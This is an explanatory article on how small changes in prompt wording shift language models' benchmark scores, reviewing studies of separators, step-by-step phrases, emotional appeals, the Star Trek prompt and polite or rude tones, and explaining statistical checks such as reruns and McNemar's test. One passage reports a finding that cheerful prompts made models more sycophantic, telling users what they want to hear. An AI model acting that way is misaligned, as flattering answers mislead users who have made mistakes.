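# Unexplained effects of prompt wording in language models, and how to evaluate models despite them

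## How a few words can change a language model's answer

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers, including the question and any instructions, worked examples and formatting. To compare models, researchers give each one the same set of test questions, known as a benchmark, and count the correct answers. That count can depend on parts of the prompt that have nothing to do with the questions. Even a single punctuation mark can change it, and in one well-known case a Star Trek-themed prompt reportedly raised a model's score in arithmetic.

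Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, placed a few worked examples before each test question and changed only the character separating the examples. They tried 30 characters on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on subjects from history to mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B-instruct, a small open model from Meta, got 51.99% right with a line break between the examples and 33.68% with an ampersand, while guessing among the four options would give 25%. A version almost nine times larger still ranged from 64.18% to 80.23%. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 69.30% over all the characters but fell as low as 32.97% with a question mark, an unusually bad choice.

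Those models date from 2024. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews work from the same period and finds that training models to follow instructions raised their average performance but left most of their sensitivity to wording in place. Results on newer models are mixed. *AlienBench* (2026) asks models to describe a creature from another planet and scores the novelty of the result. One rewording raised Mistral Large 4's mean score from 5.16 to 7.97, while another produced a mean of 5.27, though each reworded mean comes from only ten responses. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four models on 262 small dilemmas, such as one in which a dog in a raincoat and an unframed watercolour are both out in the rain, and found no statistically reliable change in the models' choices after a paraphrase. Neither study measures whether answers are correct, so they don't show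 how much wording still affects the accuracy of newer models.

### From a prompt to an answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. A common short word is usually one token, a rare word splits into several, and punctuation marks and line breaks are also encoded as tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Software picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, so a 500-token answer takes 500 runs.

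The prompt usually contains more than the user typed. Many applications begin it with a system message, a block of standing instructions from whoever set the model up. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) prints the prompts from its mathematics tests. The prompt for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct opens with a system message giving the model's name, its maker and its role as a helpful assistant. Next come a request to put the final answer in a box and then the problem. Two DeepSeek models in the same tests received the request and the problem but no system message. Even a plain mathematics question therefore comes with added text that somebody chose, and that text may differ between models tested on the same benchmark.

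Language models commonly pick the next token in one of two ways. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Random sampling draws a token according to the probabilities, and raising a setting called temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be drawn. Greedy decoding corresponds to a temperature of zero. With random sampling, the same prompt can give a different answer each time, so a careful tester runs it repeatedly and reports the average.

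Models often write out their reasoning before the final answer, and researchers call that text a chain of thought. Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, trace the practice to discoveries about prompt wording. In 2022, one group raised mathematics scores by showing models examples of written-out reasoning, and another group then got a gain just by adding "let's think step by step" to the prompt. Developers later trained models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 to write out their reasoning. A model continues from its own chain of thought exactly as it continues from the prompt, so the effects of an early change in wording can carry through a long stretch of text.

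Finally, a scorer, which may be a text-matching rule or another model, marks each answer right or wrong. The benchmark score is normally the accuracy, which is the share of questions marked right. On a short test, each answer changes the score a lot. For example, AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, has 30 questions, so each answer is worth 3.33 percentage points.

### What happens inside the model

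Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. The model first turns the token at each position in the text into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers; GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 96. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector at a position as a residual stream. Each layer uses information from the stream to compute a result and adds it back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers so far have added.

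Each layer has two parts. One part works on every position separately. The other, attention, moves information between positions, and it is the route by which one word in a prompt can affect what the model computes at another. In simplified form, an attention head (one of several units that work side by side in a layer) adds this to the stream at position i:

A(i,1)·W·x(1) + A(i,2)·W·x(2) + … + A(i,i)·W·x(i)

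Here x(j) is the vector at position j, W is a fixed table of numbers learned in training, and the weights A(i,j) set how much position j contributes to position i. The sum stops at i because a mask blocks attention to later positions. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

The attention weights at each position are all above zero and add up to one, so an extra phrase always takes some share of the attention, however irrelevant it is. A phrase before the question can change the vectors at every position of the question, whereas a phrase after the question does not change those vectors and affects only its own position and later ones. The answer comes last, so a phrase in either place can affect it.

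### How a small difference grows

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, measured the first stage of this. They put the same questions into 12 templates with the same meaning and followed the distance between the resulting vectors from layer to layer, in models of at most 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). One might expect the layers to discard the difference in phrasing and bring the vectors together, much as an image classifier they also tested pulls pictures of the same kind closer through most of its depth. In Llama3.2-3B the distance instead rose from near zero to about 70. They connect this to the output with an inequality:

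|change in log probability of the next token| ≤ (size of the gradient) × (distance between the two vectors)

The gradient measures how steeply the log probability changes in response to small changes in the vector. Since the right-hand side of the inequality grows through the layers, the inequality allows the two prompts to give different probabilities.

That does not explain why the outputs differ, because a high upper bound allows a large change but does not cause one. The inequality also comes from an approximation that holds only when the vectors are close, and a distance of 70 may well be too large. For the image classifier, Liu and Chu scaled every vector to length one, so no distance there could exceed 2. The 70 must therefore come from unscaled vectors, and some of the rise may only reflect vectors getting longer. Their experiment of forcing the distance to zero at a chosen layer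 is more persuasive, since it consistently reduced the sensitivity.

A slight shift in probabilities matters most when two tokens are nearly tied. Even a difference in how computers round numbers can then change which token is chosen, so an extra phrase surely can too. Yuan and colleagues recorded an example in two greedy runs on the same prompt. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%; in the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the answers diverged at that point. A different hardware set-up or batch size had changed the rounding. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a similar split in 1,000 greedy answers to one request about the physicist Richard Feynman. All of them matched for 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and by the end there were 80 different texts.

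From that point the model is continuing a different text. Most such splits should be harmless, since "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both true, but some are not. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues took answers from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old, swapped in likely alternatives at each token, and had the model finish the answer many times. On one question about an actress, the correct name, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely answer until token 34, where the model abruptly switched to the wrong one, Mia Sara. Some of the decisive tokens they found were punctuation marks.

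*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives an example of how this can happen in arithmetic. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote "There are 4 friends" followed by a comma, and its solution then left out the birthday host. When the researchers turned down an internal signal that favours frequent tokens, the model wrote "invited" instead of the comma, included the host, and got the right answer. The researchers changed the model's internal signal rather than the prompt, and the paper offers only three such cases, as illustrations. The cases show that a solution can go wrong at a comma even when the better continuation is already among the model's top few candidates.

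Suppose a model is given 1,000 math word problems. It can start each answer with "The" and go straight to a result, or start with "First" and work through the steps. Its answers are right 60% of the time when they start with "The" and 90% of the time when they start with "First". Adding "Take your time." to the prompt makes the model slightly more likely to start with "First" and changes nothing else.

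| Invented figures | Original prompt | With "Take your time." |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "The" | 52% | 48% |
| Probability of "First" | 48% | 52% |
| Accuracy with greedy decoding | 60% | 90% |
| Accuracy with random sampling | 74.4% | 75.6% |

In this example, a 4-point shift in the probability of one opening changes accuracy by 30 points under greedy decoding, because every answer switches to a different opening at once. Under random sampling, accuracy changes by only 1.2 points. Real questions would not all have two openings that are almost equally likely, so a real greedy score should move much less.

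In the example, the phrase also pushes every question in the same direction. When the direction varies randomly between questions, gains and losses largely cancel. Yuan and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the MATH500 benchmark under 12 hardware set-ups, with greedy decoding and the common low-precision number format. Over 90% of the questions got answers that diverged somewhere, yet the standard deviation of the accuracy was only 1.04 percentage points. On the 30 questions of AIME'24, it was 9.15. The growth of small differences therefore accounts well for why a single answer changes, but a lasting change of many points on a large benchmark also requires a push that favours right answers, or wrong ones, across many questions.

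### The wording effect as a number

Write A(p) for a model's accuracy on a set of questions under prompt p, and A(p') for its accuracy on the same questions under a reworded prompt p'. The wording effect is the difference:

wording effect = A(p') − A(p)

The model, decoding method and scorer must stay the same, and the new wording must not change the task or the correct answers. If p is the line break and p' is the ampersand, the effect for Llama-3.1-8B-instruct on MMLU is 33.68 − 51.99 = −18.31 percentage points.

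The subtraction doesn't show how many answers changed. If, for example, a rewording made 12 wrong answers out of 100 right and 10 right answers wrong, the effect would be +2 points, although 22 answers changed. Liu and Chu use a finer measure, the change in the log probability of the correct next token, which can register an effect even when every greedy answer stays the same. Prompt sensitivity is a broader term for how much a model's results vary across many wordings of a task. Su and colleagues measure it by the gap between the best and worst of their 30 characters.

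### Three questions about a cause

Asking why a wording effect occurs can mean asking which property of the text matters, which computation inside the model it changes, or why training produced a model that responds this way. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. Holtzman and Tan make a related division, borrowed from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished between what a system does and why, the processes it uses, and how those processes are physically realised.

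The work on separators offers some evidence on the first two. To test the property of the text, Su and colleagues added a line to the prompt stating which character separated the examples. This raised Llama-3.1-8B-instruct's average score across all the separators from 29.9% to 57.8% on a benchmark of common-sense questions. The model may have been failing to tell where one example ended and the next began. Qwen2.5-7B-instruct gained less than two points from the same line, but it already scored above 80%.

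They studied the internal computation on a simpler task, in which the prompt lists pairs of keys and values and the model must return the value for a given key. Using a line break instead of a space raised Llama's attention scores for the correct key by 25%, and accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. Attention and accuracy changed together, but this doesn't show that one caused the other, and the result may not carry over to MMLU.

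The hardest of the three questions is why training would make a model respond this way. Holtzman and Tan imagine a comma that looks meaningless to people but is linked to accuracy in the training text, where mathematics answers are correct 80% of the time when the comma is well placed and 40% when it is misplaced. Training on such text could make a model respond to the comma. Holtzman and Tan also cite a real finding about ciphers that shift each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Models handled shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, and did far worse on other shifts. This pattern suggests that the training data is the cause, even without examining the model's internals. Su and colleagues leave open why training would make a model respond to the ampersand.

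## Odd phrases that were reported to raise scores

Between 2021 and early 2024, researchers and AI companies reported several phrases that seemed to make language models more accurate for no good reason. One told the model to take a deep breath, and another addressed it as the crew of a starship. The models tested are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform. Some of the phrases have an evident function, either leading the model to write out its reasoning or setting the first words of its answer. The evidence that the other phrases improve accuracy is much weaker.

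### Irrelevant instructions and step-by-step reasoning

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, tested whether a model needs a correct description of its task, which was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote more than 30 prompt templates before running the tests, so they could not adjust the wording to suit the results. A proper template asked whether we are "justified in saying that" the second sentence is true. A misleading one asked whether the text was sports news. An irrelevant one separated the two sentences with a warning that stock becomes too strong if bonito flakes boil for more than a few seconds.

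The models had between 235 million and 175 billion parameters. Most were trained on up to 256 solved examples, written out in the template being tested. GPT-3, the largest, was given its examples in the prompt instead. The models learned the task just as fast with the cooking tip as with a proper instruction, whatever the number of examples.

The irrelevant text did not beat a correct instruction, but it did far better than templates that joined the two sentences with nothing added. This is more likely because of the punctuation around the cooking tip than the tip itself. Like the proper templates, the irrelevant one put the second sentence in quotation marks and ended with a question mark, which shows the model where the second sentence begins and that an answer is due. One result for ALBERT, the smallest model, fits this explanation. When the template had only the blank for the answer between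 the two sentences, and no other words, ALBERT learned nearly as fast as with an average proper instruction once it had seen 32 examples.

The meaning of the templates still had some effect. Each model scored significantly lower with at least one type of misleading template than with proper ones. T0++, which was trained on the largest collection of written instructions, also scored differently with each type of template when it was given no examples.

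A year later, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) reported a much larger effect from another phrase. Starting the model's answer with "Let's think step by step" raised the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems. On GSM8K, a harder set of grade-school word problems that appears in most of the studies below, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, made similar gains.

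The phrase raised scores because it made the model write out a chain of thought before a second prompt asked for the final answer. In the comparison condition, the prompt ended with a cue such as "The answer is", so the model had to produce a number immediately. The phrase did not raise scores on two sets of simpler arithmetic problems, and accuracy on a benchmark of common-sense questions fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

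Kojima and colleagues also put 15 other phrases in the same place. Some of the results on MultiArith were:

| Words at the start of the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| First, | 77.3% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| (no phrase) | 17.7% |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | 17.5% |
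| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |
| It's a beautiful day. | 13.1% |

The word "First," did almost as well as "Let's think step by step", presumably because a text that begins that way usually goes on to list steps. None of the irrelevant phrases helped, so adding a few words before the answer is not enough on its own to raise scores. (A later section covers long runs of filler tokens.) The 21-point difference between "Let's think step by step" and "Let's think" is harder to explain, since both invite reasoning.

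Some of the other gains in the study came from how the test asked for an answer. The StrategyQA benchmark consists of yes/no questions, so guessing gives about 50%. Without the phrase, text-davinci-002 scored 12.7%, probably because many of its outputs contained nothing the scorer could read as a yes or a no. When Kojima and colleagues changed the answer cue to "The answer is", the score without any reasoning rose to 54.3%, about the same as the 54.8% with step-by-step reasoning. On MultiArith the same change added only five points, so it explains little of the large gain there.

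### Emotional appeals and deep breaths

In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried phrases less connected to the task. They wrote 11 sentences, including "This is very important to my career", and added one at a time to the end of ordinary prompts. Most of the sentences are only encouragement or statements that the task is important, but a few are requests to make sure of the answer or take another look, which might be useful.

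They tested six models, among them ChatGPT and GPT-4, and reported relative improvements of 8% on a set of 24 simple tasks and 115% on 21 harder ones from a collection called BIG-Bench. The averages are much less striking:

| Average over six models | Original prompt | Average of the 11 sentences | Best of the 11 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks, no worked examples | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 |
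| Simple tasks, five worked examples | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 |
| BIG-Bench tasks, no worked examples | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |

An emotional sentence picked at random would therefore have added 0.33, 2.05 or 0.45 points. The 115% seems to be the mean of two gains, both calculated from the best of the 11 sentences. The BIG-Bench score rose 17% with prompts written by people, from 10.16 to 11.92, and 213% with prompts from an automatic prompt-writing method, from 2.39 to 7.47. On this scale, 0 is random guessing and 100 is human expert level, so the larger gain is five points from a starting level barely above guessing.

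Choosing the best of 11 sentences raises a score even if none of them has any effect. Suppose 11 useless sentences gave scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best would on average be about 3 points above the mean, which is roughly the gap in the first row of the table. The scores did vary by chance, because Li and colleagues sampled the answers of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2 at a temperature of 0.7. On the simple tasks without examples, GPT-4's average fell from 80.75 to 78.96 and two other models also did worse, although Li and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across all the models. They also report an average gain of 10.9% when 106 people rated longer answers from GPT-4, but this is a separate result about how people judge the text.

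An automatic search found "Take a deep breath" two months later. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) had one language model propose instructions and another use them to solve GSM8K problems. The first model then received the proposals with their scores and proposed eight more. Each round used the same 3.5% of the training questions, about 260 of them, and the resulting instructions were then tested on the full test set of 1,319 questions. The model solving the problems was a version of Google's PaLM 2-L that had not been trained to follow instructions. The instruction was placed at the beginning of the answer, as in the work of Kojima and colleagues.

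| Start of PaLM 2-L's answer | Accuracy on the GSM8K test |
|---|---|
| Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step. | 80.2% |
| Break this down. | 79.9% |
| Let's think step by step. | 71.8% |
| Let's solve the problem. | 60.8% |
| (nothing) | 34.0% |

The instruction to take a deep breath became famous, but the rest of the sentence asks for step-by-step work, which was already known to raise scores. With "Break this down.", which doesn't mention breathing, the model got only about four fewer questions right. The famous sentence also benefited from selection, since Yang and colleagues list the instruction with the highest test score for each pairing of models. When they used text-bison, a Google model that did have training to follow instructions, scores varied much less, from 56.8% with no instruction to 68.5% with the best one.

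The same paper reports a result that is much harder to explain. PaLM 2-L scored 71.8% with "Let's think step by step." and 60.5% with "Let's solve the problem together.", but only 49.4% with "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step.", which combines the two. The 22-point gap between the first and the last amounts to almost 300 questions, far too many to be explained by which questions happened to be on the test. Both sentences ask for step-by-step work, so their apparent purpose cannot explain the gap. Greedy decoding may have made it larger, as in the invented example with "The" and "First". Yang and colleagues treat such gaps as a difficulty for their search and generate several instructions in each round to address it, but they do not suggest a cause.

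### Choosing how the answer begins

Anthropic's post *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* (December 2023) reports that adding one sentence raised the model's score from 27% to 98% on a test by Gregory Kamradt. Kamradt had hidden a sentence in a long document made of Paul Graham's essays about startups. The hidden sentence recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco. When asked for the most fun thing to do in the city, Claude 2.1 often replied that the essays gave no definitive answer. Anthropic got the higher score by running the test again with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:" at the start of the model's response.

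The added sentence has a clear function. Once an answer begins by introducing a relevant sentence, quoting one is a far more natural continuation than declining to answer. The Decoder, a news site, nevertheless presented the fix as a sign of how weird language models are.

Anthropic attributes the original low score to training that discouraged Claude from making claims a document doesn't support, which left it reluctant to rely on a sentence that looked out of place. The post also tested a question about a sentence that belonged to one of the essays, describing a snapshot of a website before its sale to Yahoo. Claude 2.1 answered correctly wherever that essay stood in the document, even without the sentence added to the prompt. This suggests that the low score came from reluctance rather than an inability to find things in long texts, although the evidence is one sentence in a developer's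 test of its own product. The 27% score was therefore a poor measure of how well the model could search a document. Willison (2024), in *Long context prompting tips*, notes that Anthropic's documentation recommended a similar technique, having Claude extract relevant quotations before it answers.

### Sixty system messages

The Star Trek story comes from Battle and Gollapudi (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*. They worked at the software company VMware and began with a simpler question, which was whether "positive thinking" in the system message improves arithmetic. They built their messages from three parts:

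- an opener, such as "You are highly intelligent." or "You are a professor of mathematics."
- a description of the task, such as "Solve the following math problem."
- a closer, which could be "This will be fun!", "Take a deep breath and think carefully." or "I really need your help!"

Any part could also be absent. Five openers, three descriptions and four closers, counting absence as an option each time, give 60 combinations. Battle and Gollapudi tried all of them on three open models, Mistral-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama2-70B, using the first 10, 25, 50 and 100 questions of the GSM8K test. Every prompt contained four worked examples, and they ran each message both with and without a request to reason step by step. With that request, the results on 100 questions were:

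| Model | No system message | Mean of all 60 | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 35% | 40.3% | 35% | 44% |
| Llama2-13B | 47% | 45.4% | 41% | 49% |
| Llama2-70B | 63% | 66.2% | 62% | 70% |

The request to reason had a much larger effect than any of the cheerful messages. With neither this request nor a system message, the three models scored 9%, 7% and 18%, and asking for reasoning raised their scores by 26 to 45 points. The messages also made little difference when the models weren't asked to reason. In that condition, each model's scores varied by at most three points on the 100 questions, and Llama2-70B did best with no message.

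When Mistral-7B reasoned step by step, having no system message gave the lowest score, or tied for it, on all four sets of questions. This may not be evidence that positive thinking helps, because the prompt-building code that Battle and Gollapudi print keeps the system message markers even when the message is empty. The unusual empty block may have lowered the score, in which case almost any text would have helped.

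The experiment also gives some idea of what the phrase "take a deep breath" does on its own, because the prompt already asked for step-by-step reasoning. For Llama2-70B, the message "Take a deep breath and think carefully." gave the same score as no message on 25 questions and on 50, and got one more question right out of 100. "You are a professor of mathematics." by itself also gained one question out of 100. The two combined with "Solve the following math problem." scored 69%, but the same combination without the deep-breath sentence scored 70%, the highest score of all. On 50 questions, the highest-scoring message was a different one that ended with "I really need your help!"

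Battle and Gollapudi concluded that "the only real trend may be no trend". They used at most 100 questions, so a small trend would have been hard to detect.

### The Star Trek prompt

In the next experiment, a software library called DSPy optimised the prompts automatically. It had each model write candidate system messages and answer openings for itself, then tested them on a separate set of GSM8K questions, equal in number to the evaluation questions. With 50 questions in each set, the winning system message for Llama2-70B was an order to "plot a course through this turbulence and locate the source of the anomaly". The winning answer opening began with "Captain's Log, Stardate" and went on to announce that the course had been successfully plotted.

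This prompt got 66% of the questions used to choose it right, the highest such score of any optimised prompt in the study. On the 50 evaluation questions it got 52%. The same model with no system message got 60% on those evaluation questions, and the worst of the 60 handwritten messages got 56%. The full results for Llama2-70B are:

| Questions in each set | No system message, evaluation questions | Optimised prompt, questions used to choose it | Optimised prompt, evaluation questions |
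|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| 25 | 64% | 60% | 64% |
| 50 (Star Trek) | 60% | 66% | 52% |
| 100 | 63% | 61% | 60% |

Across all three models and four sizes, the optimised prompts did better than no system message on the evaluation questions three times, tied three times and did worse six times. The evaluation sets overlap, so these are not 12 independent tests, but the results give little support to the idea that strange prompts from an optimiser make these models better at arithmetic.

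Battle and Gollapudi reached a more favourable conclusion because they compared the optimised prompts with the best handwritten messages and averaged each prompt's scores over the two sets of questions. At 50 questions, Llama2-70B's best handwritten message scored 68% on the evaluation questions and 44% on the other set, an average of 56%. The Star Trek prompt averaged 59%, three points higher. Both averages include a score on questions that helped to select the prompt, and each prompt had a large lead on those questions. The handwritten message's 68% was the best of 60 results, and the Star Trek prompt scored 66% on the questions used to choose it. There is no score without a system message for that second set, so it is unknown how much of the 66% was a gain.

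New Scientist (2024) first reported the Star Trek result, and other outlets followed. Quartz wrote that chatbots do better at mathematics when users tell them to pretend they are on Star Trek. It also repeated earlier claims about offering models money or threatening them. Business Insider wrote that the prompt had "dramatically improved" a model's ability to solve grade-school problems. Battle and Gollapudi had encouraged this reading by presenting the result in their paper as a sign that Star Trek can improve mathematical reasoning.

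Their evaluation scores do not support that. The prompt won a search, but its lead over no message did not appear on questions outside the search. The scores do not show that the prompt does harm either, because 52% and 60% are only four questions apart. Even if the prompt had lost four answers and gained none, a split that one-sided would happen by chance one time in eight. The optimiser also changed the system message and the opening of the answer together, so even a real gain would not have shown which of them was responsible, or whether the Star Trek theme mattered.

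The New Scientist article quotes a remark that the internet contains a lot of Star Trek references, which might begin to explain the effect if there were one. It also quotes Catherine Flick of Staffordshire University, who warned readers against addressing chatbots as "commander" and said that the model "is not a Trekkie". She also suggested that the prompt makes the model use a different set of weights, which is not quite right. These models have the same weights whatever the prompt, and the wording changes only the values that the model computes with them.

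Some of the less famous prompts from the same search are stranger. With 100 questions, Mistral-7B's winning prompt was an instruction to output "even" or "odd" depending on the sum of two numbers. The model got 39% of the word problems right with it, compared with 35% with no message. Llama2-13B's prompt was an instruction to solve the equation 2x + 3 = 7, and the model scored 46%, compared with 47% with no message. The models evidently solved the word problems anyway. Webson and Pavlick found something similar with the cooking tip. The four worked examples in each prompt may have been enough to show the task.

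### Irrelevant additions and newer models

In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested emotional wording on Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2, open models released well after the ones above. They put a sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before each question and left the question itself unchanged. The six benchmarks included GSM8K, medical examination questions and questions about social situations.

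Adding an emotional sentence usually changed accuracy little. Accuracy changed least on the mathematics and medical questions and varied more on the social ones, where a speaker's mood could plausibly bear on the answer. Going from "I am happy" to "I am extremely happy" made only a modest further difference on the medical questions. GPT-4o wrote the sentences for the main experiment, so Zhao and colleagues also had four graduate students write their own for a sample of medical questions, and found the same pattern. These results fit the small averages that Li and colleagues found in 2023 much better than their headline figure of 115%.

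Zhao and colleagues report a more reliable gain from a small neural network that picks an emotion for each question. They trained it on the benchmarks' training questions and tested it on others, which avoids the problem with the Star Trek prompt. If the gain holds up, emotional sentences help on some questions and hurt on others, so the effects mostly cancel when every question gets the same sentence.

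Patel and Liang (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, are more positive about fixed wording. They compared prompts expressing joy, encouragement, anger and insecurity, and found that the positive ones made answers more accurate and less toxic but also made the models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. A cheerful prompt could therefore raise a benchmark score while making the model less useful to someone who has made a mistake.

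Developers still recommend some short additions. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide with sample code for Claude Opus 5.5, advises giving the model a role in the system message and states that even one sentence makes a difference. Its example role is a coding assistant that specialises in Python. The guide says a role focuses the model's behaviour and tone, which is a weaker claim than saying it improves accuracy. A role that matches the task is also not an irrelevant phrase.

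## Checking that a wording effect is real

Two prompts rarely get the same score, so a gap between them needs checking before anyone tries to explain it. The gap may come from chance variation in the model's answers, the particular questions on the test, trying many prompts and keeping the best, or a scorer that misreads some answers. The checks for these problems use only the model's outputs, so they work even when a developer keeps the model's internals private.

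A small study of politeness passes some of the checks and fails others. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) gave GPT-4o a test of 50 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, science and history, with each question written in five tones. One of the very polite openings was "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and one of the very rude ones was "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" The neutral version had no opening phrase. The model had to reply with just a letter, and it took the test ten times in each tone.

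| Tone | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest run |
|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 80.8% | 80%, 82% |
| Polite | 81.4% | 80%, 82% |
| Neutral | 82.2% | 82%, 84% |
| Rude | 82.8% | 82%, 84% |
| Very rude | 84.8% | 82%, 86% |

In Dobariya and Kumar's results, accuracy rises with each step towards rudeness. They compared every pair of tones with a t-test and report that eight of the ten differences are statistically significant, meaning that the p-value was below 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two prompts were equally good. They report a p-value of 0.0 for the difference between very polite and very rude prompts.

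### Rerun the same prompt

Running a prompt several times shows how much its score varies with no change in wording. Repeated runs are needed even with greedy decoding, because rounding differences can change the output. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026), GPT-4o answered 570 MMLU questions ten times in each of seven tones at a temperature of zero. The neutral prompt's score ranged from 86.84% to 89.12% across its ten runs, a difference of 13 questions. The averages for the seven tones varied less, from 87.84% to 89.04%.

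The rude prompt had the highest average score and the neutral one the lowest, but the neutral prompt's best run scored a point higher than the rude prompt's worst. A tester who ran each prompt only once could therefore have picked the wrong prompt as the best. Some models' scores vary less between runs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite got the same score on every run of a given prompt.

The 2025 result passes this check. No very polite run scored above 82% and no very rude run scored below 82%, so GPT-4o probably did better on these 50 questions with very rude prompts. Some doubt remains because Dobariya and Kumar tested one tone at a time, and a provider can change its model or servers between batches. Alternating the prompts is safer.

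### Compare the prompts question by question

The gap between very polite and very rude prompts is 4 points, or two questions out of 50. Ten runs make the measurement on those 50 questions more precise, but they do not add any questions. With N questions and R runs of each, the uncertainty in the average gap is roughly:

(standard error)² = (V_questions + V_runs / R) / N

V_questions measures how much the effect of the wording varies between questions, and V_runs measures how much the gap on a single question varies between runs. Extra runs shrink only V_runs / R. If the aim is to learn whether rudeness helps on questions of this kind in general, only more questions can reduce the rest of the uncertainty.

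The t-test in the 2025 study used the ten run scores as its data, so it accounted only for variation between runs. If a model gave nearly identical answers every time, a thousand runs would repeat the same two-question gap and push the p-value towards zero, but the tester still wouldn't know whether the wording mattered on other questions.

McNemar's test treats questions as the data instead. It uses only the questions that the model gets right with one prompt and wrong with the other. The published averages do not show how many there were, so these counts are invented to give similar scores:

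| Invented counts | Right with the rude prompt | Wrong with the rude prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the polite prompt | 38 | 2 |
| Wrong with the polite prompt | 4 | 6 |

The polite prompt gets 40 questions right and the rude prompt gets 42. Six results changed, with four questions gained and two lost. If the prompts were equally good, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability that six tosses split four to two or more unevenly:

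p = 2 × (1 + 6 + 15) / 2⁶ = 44/64 ≈ 0.69

The numbers 1, 6 and 15 count the ways to get zero, one or two heads in six tosses, and the factor of 2 accounts for a split in the other direction. A gap of two questions cannot be convincing, because even in the strongest case, two gained and none lost, the p-value is 0.5. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six questions gained and none lost, which is a gap of 12 points on a 50-question test.

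Comparing the two prompts question by question is still much better than treating their scores as separate samples. With the invented counts, pairing reduces the standard error of the gap from 7.7 points to 4.9, because it accounts for how often the two prompts get the same result. The 95% confidence interval is then about −6 to +14 points. If rudeness really turned 8% of answers from wrong to right and 4% from right to wrong, a tester would need about 580 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

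If the tester runs each question several times, they can average its results under each prompt, subtract one average from the other, and analyse the differences across questions. This uses the reruns without counting them as new questions.

In a second paper, *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) reran the 50 questions on GPT-4o in February 2026. Very polite prompts scored 82.2%, very rude ones 82.6% and neutral ones 80.4%. The lead of very rude prompts over very polite ones had shrunk from two questions to a fifth of a question. In 2025, their test across runs had found very polite prompts significantly worse than neutral ones (p = 0.0024). In the 2026 runs, very polite prompts were significantly better (p = 0.023). The original pattern did not last, though OpenAI may have changed the model in the meantime.

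The same paper also shows how misleading a 50-question test can be, even with no variation between runs. On that test, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 92% with very rude prompts and 84% with neutral ones, a gap of four questions. But on 570 MMLU questions, very rude prompts scored 3.9 points lower than neutral ones. Since the model's answers were effectively identical on every run, Dobariya and Kumar could not use a statistical test over runs. They used McNemar's test instead, which gave a p-value of 0.015 after a correction for the number of comparisons. A prompt full of flattery scored 10.4 points below neutral, a difference of 59 questions. Its corrected p-value was below one in a hundred million, so that effect is surely real for this model and this set of prompts.

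### Correct for the number of prompts tried

When a tester compares the original prompt with 20 rewordings that have no real effect, on average one of them will reach a p-value below 0.05. The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies every p-value by the number of comparisons. Holm's method, which is less strict, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on.

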